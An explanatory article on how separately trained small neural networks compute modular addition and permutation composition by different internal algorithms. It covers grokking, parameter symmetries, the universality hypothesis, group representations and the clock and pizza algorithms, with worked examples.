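# Neural networks that compute the same function with different internal algorithms

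## Background: one function, many possible computations

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Two networks trained separately can give the same answer to every possible question in their task but reach it in different ways. How often this happens and how deep the differences go are questions for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out a trained network's computation from its weights.

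The best evidence that networks can compute the same function with different algorithms comes from networks far too small for practical use. Some do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and others compose permutations of five objects. Since 2023, researchers have completely reverse-engineered several of these networks, but they still disagree about how many different algorithms they have found.

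### Function, algorithm and implementation

Suppose two people each sort a shuffled pile of numbered cards. One picks up the cards one at a time and slides each into its place among those already in hand. The other splits the pile in half, sorts each half by this same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the lower of the two top cards. The first method is called insertion sort and the second merge sort. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so the two methods compute the same function, because both turn every shuffled pile into the same ordered pile. They are different algorithms because their steps differ. On a thousand cards, insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons on average, and merge sort needs fewer than 10,000.

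The implementation is the level below the algorithm. Merge sort is the same algorithm whether it runs in Python, in C or by hand. A neural network's implementation is its list of weights. A programmer who writes merge sort knows the algorithm beforehand, whereas researchers studying a trained network can inspect its weights and run it to check the function, but have to infer the algorithm. Everyday usage also doesn't settle when two descriptions of a computation describe the same algorithm, and researchers proposed formal criteria only in 2025 and 2026.

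### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces it with a clock, where p is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In experiments, researchers usually take p to be a prime. That paper uses 59, and *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113. With p = 113 there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so anyone can check a network on all of them.

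Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a single-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models. Its input is a row of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign.

1. The network looks up an embedding for each symbol, a learned list of 128 numbers. (It also adds a learned list that marks the symbol's position.)
2. Attention moves information from a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each of four attention "heads" calculates from the embeddings a set of positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to blend what stands at the different positions.
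3. A hidden layer of 512 neurons works on the result. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.
4. A last set of weights turns the 512 neuron activities into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

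Most of these operations are multiplication by fixed weights and addition. The exceptions are ReLU and the input-dependent blending in attention. Without them, the logit for an answer c would be one number that depends on a plus another that depends on b, and no such sum can do modular addition. Summed over all pairs (a, b), the logits of the correct answers would equal the logits of the answers that are one too high, because each total includes every combination of an input and an answer exactly once. The correct answer therefore could not have the higher logit on every pair. A non-linear operation has to combine a and b, and much of the later dispute is about what that operation is.

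The logits also make "the same function" ambiguous. Two networks may predict the same answer for all 12,769 pairs but produce different logits. In most work on modular addition, the phrase means the same predictions.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) began this line of work with the experiments in *Grokking*, in which they gave networks each number as a separate abstract symbol. The networks started with no notion of number and had to learn any arithmetic from the equations in which the symbols occurred. Power and colleagues point out that this makes some different-looking tasks identical. For example, multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 5 is the same task as adding modulo 4 if 1, 2, 4 and 3 are renamed 0, 1, 2 and 3. The product 2 × 4 = 3 then becomes the sum 1 + 2 = 3.

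### Training and grokking

Before training, a random number generator sets the weights. A number called the seed determines the generator's output, so changing the seed changes the starting weights. Training then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, which measures how far the logits are from favouring the correct answers. Settings that a person chooses before training, such as the number of neurons or the size of each adjustment, are called hyperparameters. Many researchers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the adjustments that lower the loss keep enlarging it.

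Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800 sums, and tested on the others. Their networks soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the rest. Then, after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had discovered this delayed jump and named it grokking. In their most dramatic run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training data in under a thousand steps but needed close to a million to get the other half right.

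The network changes more gradually than the sudden jump in test accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues identified the part of the computation that their final network relied on, then measured how earlier versions performed with only that part and without it. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, the general method developed alongside the memorized answers, with no visible effect on unseen sums. In a third phase, up to pass 14,000, the memorized answers disappeared and test accuracy rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute the replacement to weight decay, since the general method does the same job with smaller weights.

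It is less clear how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Yet Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, though in their other experiments it more than halved the data a network needed compared with most alternatives. Weight decay seems to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks.

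Grokking is a crude example of different computations giving the same answers. The network makes identical predictions on the training sums at pass 1,400 and pass 14,000, but it recalls the answers at the earlier pass and applies a rule at the later one. Testing on unseen sums reveals this difference. It is harder to tell apart networks that have all grokked, because they agree on the entire table even though they may follow different rules.

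### Differences that do not count

Almost any two trained networks have different weights, but some of those differences are mere bookkeeping. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3 × ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 × ReLU(4 − x)

At x = 1 the neurons have activities 1 and 3, and the output is 3 + 15 = 18. Now list the neurons in the opposite order, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. The list of weights has changed and nothing else has. Or triple the weight and the bias going into the first neuron and divide its outgoing weight by three:

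f(x) = 1 × ReLU(6x − 3) + 5 × ReLU(4 − x)

The first neuron's activity at x = 1 is now 3 instead of 1, but the output is still 18. The output stays the same at every x because ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. In both cases, each neuron still detects the same thing and contributes the same amount to the output, so it would be unreasonable to call either result a new mechanism.

Researchers call such changes parameter symmetries. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Zhao, Walters and Yu trace the observation about reordering to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Reordering works with any activation function, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). For the 512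 neurons of the modular addition network, this number has more than 1,100 digits, and rescaling turns each ordering into a continuous family of equivalent parameter settings. Attention has another symmetry because its blending weights depend on a product of two matrices, so any invertible change to one can be undone in the other.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites proofs that, leaving aside exceptional weight settings, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that exactly preserve the function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Deeper networks can have more such symmetries. These proofs require the function to stay the same on every possible input, including fractional and negative ones, but a network for modular addition only ever receives p² different inputs. Two such networks can agree on all of those inputs and differ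 on others, which allows them to use different methods.

The smallest example is XOR, the task of outputting 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two hand-made solutions with two neurons each:

- ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)
- ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

The upper formula computes how far apart the inputs are. The lower one counts the ones and resets the total to zero if there are two. They agree on all four input pairs of the task, but at x = y = ½ the upper formula gives 0 and the lower gives 1. No reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Training produces such variety on its own. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and found six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that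 compute different functions.

A common way to look for different mechanisms is to check whether inputs that produce similar neuron activity in one network also do so in another. In the same paper, Theiss and colleagues prove that in networks with more neurons than they need, this pattern of similarities can vary enormously while the function stays exactly the same, for instance because some neurons are active but have no net effect on the output. Some pairs of their XOR networks compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns, while other pairs compute different functions but have highly correlated patterns. Differences in activity are therefore weak evidence of different computation unless there is a rule for choosing among equivalent networks. Under certain conditions, always choosing the one with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, and weight decay pushes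 networks in that direction.

### The universality hypothesis

Before the work on modular addition, researchers had already asked whether separately trained networks learn the same things. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of test images correctly. They then paired neurons across networks by the correlation of their activities, which ignores the neurons' order and scale. Many neurons had a near-perfect counterpart, but in the first layer 17% of one network's neurons had no partner in another network with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

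Those figures could mean that the networks learned different features, or that they learned the same features but spread them differently over their neurons. The second explanation accounts for a good part of the mismatch in the first two layers, where a weighted sum of a few neurons in one network (4.7 on average in the first layer) could predict a neuron in the other fairly well. Such predictions were poor in the deeper layers, and Li and colleagues could not tell why.

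In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea into a universality hypothesis, which states that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a feature as a function of the input that the network computes internally, typically a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. As support, they pointed to neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks of different design, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that correlations like those of 2015 could not settle the matter, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same pictures without being the same feature.

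Much of the appeal of the hypothesis was practical. Taking a network apart is slow, and the findings are far more useful if they carry over to other networks. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these did not change every year. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), either the lessons of small networks transfer to the large ones people use, or the field should put its effort into automated tools that can interpret the large ones directly. The paper also separated a strong form of the hypothesis, in which similarly trained networks share the same circuits, from a weak form, in which each training run draws its circuits from a common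 family.

Small mathematical tasks make it easier to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm. If researchers can decode each network's whole computation, they can compare the algorithms directly instead of guessing from correlations.

The hypothesis also bears on the question of ontology, the set of concepts or variables in which a system represents the world. Two systems with different ontologies may make all the same predictions and still have no common term for what they are predicting about. Since 2021 several researchers have argued that the concepts of separately trained AI systems converge. Mechanisms are relevant to that claim because every mechanism operates on variables. Networks that share a mechanism therefore share its variables, but networks can also share variables and use different mechanisms. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, take different steps, but both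 work entirely by comparing one card with another. Counting sort uses tallies of how many cards bear each number, rather than comparisons, to write out the sorted list. The two XOR formulas differ more than the two comparison sorts do, since one works with a difference and the other with a count.

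## Early 2023: addition by rotation, and its extension to other groups

The first algorithm that researchers decoded in a grokked network uses angles. On a clock face, the three-hour meeting that starts at 10 moves the hour hand from 300° (10 × 30°) through another 90° (3 × 30°) to 390°. That is the same position as 30°, so the hand points to 1. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so there is no need to divide by 12 and keep the remainder. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer adds modulo 113 in much the same way, and Zhong and colleagues later named the method the clock algorithm.

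### Adding angles

For a general p, the numbers 0 to p − 1 stand at equal intervals round a circle. The frequency k sets their order, since each number stands k intervals further round than the one before it. At k = 1 the numbers stand in counting order. At k = 2 they wind round the circle twice before they come back to 0. The number a therefore has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p (in degrees, 360k/p). The algorithm has three steps:

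1. The embedding turns a into the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b into the point (cos(wb), sin(wb)).
2. The network combines the two points into the point at angle w(a + b), using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the logit cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

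A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if c is the correct remainder. Step 2 multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, so it needs the network's non-linear parts. Step 3 needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer c.

The case p = 7, k = 1 is small enough to do by hand. One interval is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. To add 2 and 4, start with their points:

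- 2 stands at 102.9°, at the point (−0.22, 0.97)
- 4 stands at 205.7°, at the point (−0.90, −0.43)

The identities give the coordinates of the sum:

- cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (0.97)(−0.43) = 0.62
- sine: (0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = −0.78

The point (0.62, −0.78) lies at 308.6°, six intervals round the circle, at the place for the number 6. Step 3 compares the point with all seven places. The table gives the resulting logits, along with those for 0 + 3.

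| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for 2 + 4 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Logit for 0 + 3 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

In both rows, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62, a margin of 0.38. Every other pair has the same margin because the logit depends only on a + b − c. In the pizza algorithm, the logit also depends on how far apart a and b are.

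With p = 113 the intervals shrink to 3.2°, and a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours: the highest wrong logit is 0.998, about 0.0015 below the correct one. Changing k does not help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one. At k = 14, for example, the answer that is off by 8 is next to it, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one interval short of a full turn.

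Nanda and colleagues explain that the network solves this problem by adding up several frequencies. At k = 35, the answer that is off by 8 is almost opposite the correct one and scores −0.99, so adding the scores at the two frequencies puts it well below the correct answer. Their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score only 2.59. The margin has grown from 0.15% of the top score to 48%.

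### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which broke the network's weights down into waves. There were 56 possible frequencies, because k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions. Only six were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of five.

The clearest evidence comes from the output end of the network. The weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their total size left over. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the neuron activity that feeds the cosine pattern of frequency k should equal cos(w(a + b)), up to scale, and the activity that feeds the sine pattern should equal sin(w(a + b)). These functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the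 variance in that activity across all input pairs. Nanda and colleagues also fitted the complete table of logits, about 1.4 million numbers, with a weighted sum of five cosines, which explained 95% of the variance.

They then used ablation, which means deleting part of a network's computation and measuring how the performance changes. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024 on unseen sums. When they deleted the ten patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same logit. When they kept the ten patterns and deleted everything else the neurons passed on, the loss fell by half, so the deleted part was evidently noise.

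The network's multiplication is harder to explain. Attention computes some of the products that step 2 needs. In two of the four heads, the blending weights vary with a and b as waves of a single frequency, and what they blend contains waves of that same frequency, so blending multiplies the two. These heads handle frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two heads mainly make the embedding larger. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 have to come from the ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula made of such products at one frequency. The formula describes what the neurons output, but it does not explain how they multiply using ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero.

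The first public version of the research, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in August 2022. In a later review of the post, the author admitted that the team "didn't fully understand" some details of even this small model.

Other training runs gave the same kind of network with different numbers in it. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with four more seeds and obtained these frequencies:

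- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

No frequency occurs in more than two of the five networks. Nanda and colleagues also made larger changes, varying the amount of training data, adding a second layer, and using the primes 53 and 109. Every network that had weight decay and generalized still used some version of the algorithm. Networks that they trained with dropout, which turns off neurons at random during training, used between five and nine frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers given as pictures. The network is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators.

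Whether two networks with different frequencies have different solutions depends on the level of description. In the discussion below the 2022 post, its author counted a separate solution for each of the 56 frequencies and noted that no reordering of neurons turns one into another. Renaming the numbers, however, does. Changing every number a to 14a (modulo 113) keeps all sums correct, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b), and turns a circle of frequency 14 into a circle of frequency 1. Each frequency therefore gives the same algorithm with different constants. The renaming also shows that the addition table favors no frequency, so the starting weights and the particular sums in the training set must determine which ones a network learns.

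### From rotations to matrices

Chughtai and colleagues found that the method extends beyond addition to any finite group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative, there must be an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, with 0 as the identity and 113 − a as the inverse of any non-zero a.

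Permutations form groups too. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call this group S5. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If three cards start in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but swapping the last two and then the first two gives C, A, B.

Matrices can capture this, but angles can't, because turning by 30° and then 90° is the same as turning by 90° and then 30°. A matrix is a grid of numbers that describes a transformation of space, such as a rotation or a reflection, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one transformation after the other. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a so that multiplying the matrices matches the group's own operation, meaning that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

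One representation of S5 turns each permutation into a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that shuffles a list of five numbers. Shuffling changes nothing if the five numbers are equal, so the 5 × 5 matrices contain a part on which every permutation acts as the number 1. Splitting off that part leaves a set of 4 × 4 matrices that cannot be split further. A representation with this property is called irreducible, and this one is called the "standard" representation.

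The "sign" representation is simpler still. Any permutation can be made by a series of swaps. Different series can make the same permutation, but they all have an even number of swaps or all have an odd number. The sign is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Composing two permutations multiplies their signs. For example, one odd permutation followed by another is even, just as (−1) × (−1) = 1.

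Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, and all its other representations are combinations of them. S5 has seven, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the two with dimension 1 is the trivial representation, which assigns the number 1 to every group element and is useless for computation.

The last concept needed is the character of a matrix, which is its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In a 5 × 5 shuffling matrix, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place. The standard representation has one dimension fewer, so its character is that number minus one. The character is 4 for the identity, 2 for a swap, and −1 for a permutation that moves all five objects. In any representation of dimension d, the character is at most d, and it equals d only when the matrix is the identity matrix.

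Chughtai and colleagues use this fact to pick out the correct answer. The left column gives their algorithm for any group, and the right column gives the same steps for addition modulo p.

| Any group | Addition modulo p |
|---|---|
| 1. Embed a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) | Embed a and b as rotations by wa and wb |
| 2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab) | Combine them into a rotation by w(a + b) |
| 3. Score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) | Score each answer c by 2cos(w(a + b − c)) |

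Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the correct answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab, leaving the identity, and the trace is at its maximum. On the clock, the inverse corresponds to turning back by the angle wc.

The right column is the clock algorithm. A rotation by an angle θ has the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Multiplying two such matrices produces the two trigonometric identities of step 2. The trace is 2cos θ, so the scores in the example with p = 7 double, from 1 and 0.62 to 2 and 1.25. The frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found are therefore irreducible representations of the group of numbers modulo 113.

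One representation is enough for the whole task if it is faithful, meaning it assigns a different matrix to each element. The standard representation is faithful, but the sign representation is not, because it determines only whether the answer is even or odd, which leaves 60 possible permutations in either case.

### A network that composes permutations

Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network that learned S5. The network takes a pair of permutations and outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible results. It has no attention, and consists of one embedding for the left permutation, another for the right, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and output weights. It trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 passes and grokked.

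If the network uses this algorithm, its logits should be a weighted sum of characters. Chughtai and colleagues compared the logits with the character of each representation and found a correlation of 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation, and zero for the rest. They call the first two the network's key representations. The characters of these two are uncorrelated with each other, so each explains a share of the variance equal to its squared correlation, about 59% and 26%, for a total of 84.8%. Logits made from these two characters alone gave a loss 70% lower than the network's own logits did.

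The same two representations appear in the weights. The embeddings use only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign. The neurons are also split between the representations, with 119 dealing only with the standard representation, 7 only with the sign, and 2 always off.

For the sign, Chughtai and colleagues could follow the multiplication neuron by neuron. Write s for the sign of the left permutation and t for the sign of the right one. Four neurons suffice:

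ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

If the signs agree, one of the first two terms equals 2 and the others are zero. If they differ, one of the subtracted terms equals 2, so the total is −2. The neurons can compute a product using only addition and a cutoff at zero because s and t each take only two values. This is the XOR task again, with +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1.

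The 4 × 4 matrices are harder to analyze. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the network uses a larger version of the same trick to multiply them, but they did not trace it through individual neurons. They searched the neurons' joint activity for the entries of the product ρ(ab) and recovered the matrices almost exactly. But the product accounts for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, while another 76.7% reflects ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately.

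The ablations suggest that the network's performance depends almost entirely on this small share. Removing the separate terms did not change the loss, but removing the product destroyed performance. The table shows the effect of deleting different parts. For comparison, equal logits for all 120 answers would give a loss of 4.79.

| Deleted part | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0000024 |
| Sign product, from the neurons | 0.0009 |
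| Standard product, from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Sign character, from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Standard character, from the logits | 7.23 |
| Both characters, from the logits | 7.60 |

Without the sign representation, the loss is still tiny, but it is several hundred times what it was. The sign representation can't solve the task alone, but it helps by widening the margin between the correct answer and the closest wrong ones. With the standard character alone, the correct answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. One swap always reverses the sign, so adding half the sign character raises the correct answer to 4.5 and lowers those wrong answers to 1.5. Wrong answers that differ by a rotation of three objects have the same sign as the correct answer, so they rise from 1 to 1.5. The margin grows from 2 to 3.

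Later work supports the idea that these networks store representations. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained similar networks on S5. The networks typically needed 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs, but only 150 when their embeddings and output weights were confined to the 16 directions of a single four-dimensional representation. With 16 random directions, the networks could not fit the training data.

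That result describes what the network stores but not how it combines the stored permutations. A network could store permutations in those 16 directions without multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional sign representation.

### Strong and weak universality

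Chughtai and colleagues could use their list of possible solutions to test the universality hypothesis directly. The features here are irreducible representations, and the circuits are the weights that store, multiply and score them. If strong universality holds, similarly trained networks should learn the same representations and circuits. Weak universality requires only that they learn solutions from this one family, and which ones a network learns in a given run can be partly arbitrary.

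They trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon and of a regular 61-sided polygon, the permutations of five objects (S5) and of six objects, and the 60 even permutations of five objects. For each group, they trained both the attention-free network and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues with four seeds each, for a total of 56 networks. They also trained the attention-free network on S5 with 50 seeds.

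The evidence for a common family is good but uneven. For every group, a few key representations explained at least 99% of the embeddings on average in the attention-free networks, and deleting the product terms of those representations pushed the average loss above that of uniform guessing. The fit to the logits varied much more, from 93% to 99% for the two addition groups but only 25% to 85% for the other five. The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues decoded in detail had the best fit of the 40 networks trained on those five groups. They attribute the gap to ReLU, which can only approximate multiplication and leaves by-products in the logits.

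Another test kept only the product terms in the neurons and deleted everything else. This lowered the average loss of the attention-free S5 networks from 0.00001 to 0.0000002, as expected if the rest is noise. But it raised the average loss of the attention-free networks that add modulo 113 from 0.00002 to 0.007, and in one transformer for addition modulo 118 the loss rose from almost zero to 1.01. Something outside the described algorithm was therefore contributing in these modular addition networks. Zhong and colleagues soon found the pizza algorithm in attention-free networks for modular addition.

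The evidence against strong universality is easier to interpret. On addition modulo 113, the four attention-free networks learned different sets of 13, 11, 15 and 10 frequencies. The transformers learned only three or four each, although they have more weights. On S5, two of the four attention-free networks learned just the sign and the standard representation. A third also learned a five-dimensional representation, and the fourth learned four representations in all.

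The order in which networks learn representations varies too. S5 networks nearly always learn the sign first. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues decoded, the sign appeared after about 250 passes, and the standard representation only after about 50,000. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar delay in 2026. At step 10,000, the sign made up 96% of the part of the logits that representations can explain. But one of the attention-free networks for permutations of six objects learned a five-dimensional representation first and never learned the sign. With another seed, the S5 network grokked twice. Its loss on unseen pairs fell, levelled off while a five-dimensional representation formed, and then fell again.

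Chughtai and colleagues had expected simplicity to predict which representations a network would learn. A representation of dimension d takes up d² directions in the embedding, so they thought that S5 networks would learn only the two four-dimensional representations, the smallest faithful ones, and that neither would be consistently more common than the other. The table compares this expectation with the 50 runs. A representation gives the correct answer a score equal to its dimension, and the third column shows the highest score it gives to any wrong answer.

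| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Highest wrong score | Frequency in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | among the two most common |
| Standard × sign | 4 | 1 | less common |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 1 | less common |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 1 | less common |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 1 | never |

Networks generally learned smaller representations more often, but dimension alone doesn't reliably predict how common a representation is. The two five-dimensional representations appeared about as often as the four-dimensional "standard × sign", in which each standard matrix is multiplied by the sign of its permutation. The standard representation, also four-dimensional, was more common than standard × sign, even though standard × sign has a larger margin (3 rather than 2) and Chughtai and colleagues confirm that it performs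 better for the same total size of weights.

Jeong and colleagues' results make this preference look firmer. All 20 of their unmodified runs on S5 settled on the same one of the two four-dimensional representations. However, all 20 used the same training pairs, and the researchers could reverse the outcome with a small change to the starting weights, so they call it a default and not a rule. The networks also differed in how much of the embedding the winning representation took up, measured by squared size. Its share was only 33% to 57% in eight of them, compared with a median of about 90% across all 20. Later research studied the causes of such differences.

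Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results are compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Interpretability research often studies a single network in depth, and they recommend that researchers who decode a behaviour in one model check it in several others. Their detailed study of one S5 network uncovered two of the six useful representations, and they learned what other networks do only by training many more.

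Chughtai and colleagues still hoped that weak universality would be enough for the "periodic table" of features that Olah and colleagues had imagined, in which researchers could look up the features a given network uses. Mathematicians had already compiled such a table for finite groups. Nobody has one for language or images, and Chughtai and colleagues suggested only that one might exist.

Even for groups, the table is weaker evidence than it may seem. Any list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation in S5, is a sum of parts that belong to the seven irreducible representations, just as any sound is a sum of pure tones. Researchers who look for representations in an embedding will therefore always find some. The informative finding is that a few representations account for nearly all of the embedding. This provides a common vocabulary for describing the networks, but networks that store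 the same representations could still process them by different algorithms.

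## Mid-2023: a second algorithm for the same sums

The clock algorithm relies on multiplication, and attention can do some of it because its blending weights depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability by fixing every blending weight at 1, so the network could only add the embeddings of a and b and pass the result to its ReLU neurons. The network still learned to add modulo 59 and still placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them with the pizza algorithm, which uses absolute values instead of products.

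### Averaging two points

Both algorithms begin by placing a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/p. The clock algorithm then moves round the edge of the circle, while the pizza algorithm works inside it:

1. Average the two points, which gives the midpoint between them.
2. Double the angle at which the midpoint lies.
3. Score each answer c by how close its angle wc is to the doubled angle.

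Two trigonometric identities explain why this works:

- cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)
- sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

Halving both lines gives the coordinates of the midpoint, which is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point on the circle at angle w(a + b)/2. The midpoint's direction therefore depends on the sum of the inputs, and its distance from the centre, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, depends on their difference.

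If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the midpoint lies 180° from half the summed angle. Doubling the midpoint's angle corrects this, because twice 180° is a full turn. With p = 7 and k = 1, for example, 0 and 4 have a summed angle of 205.7°. Half of that is 102.9°, but their midpoint lies at 282.9°. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives 565.7°, which is one full turn plus 205.7°.

The name comes from the shape of the regions. For a given answer c, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to c lie on one line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two thin slices on opposite sides of the circle. To find the sum, the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

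ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately. Let the midpoint have coordinates (x, y), distance r from the centre and angle t. Zhong and colleagues give this recipe for the point at angle 2t:

- |x| − |y| = r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r cos 2t
- |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 ≈ r sin 2t

The curves |cos t| − |sin t| and cos 2t meet at every multiple of 45° and are never more than 0.17 apart. The second line is the first one turned by 45°. Each absolute value takes two neurons, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so eight neurons are enough for one circle.

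Fixed output weights then turn the doubled angle into the logit

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock algorithm's logit is the second factor alone. A network could also skip the doubling and score c by the absolute value of the midpoint's position along the line for c, but Zhong and colleagues did not commonly see this. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), Ziming Liu, one of the paper's authors, defends counting the clock and the pizza as two algorithms. Both place numbers on a circle, he says, but "how they leverage these sines and cosines are different."

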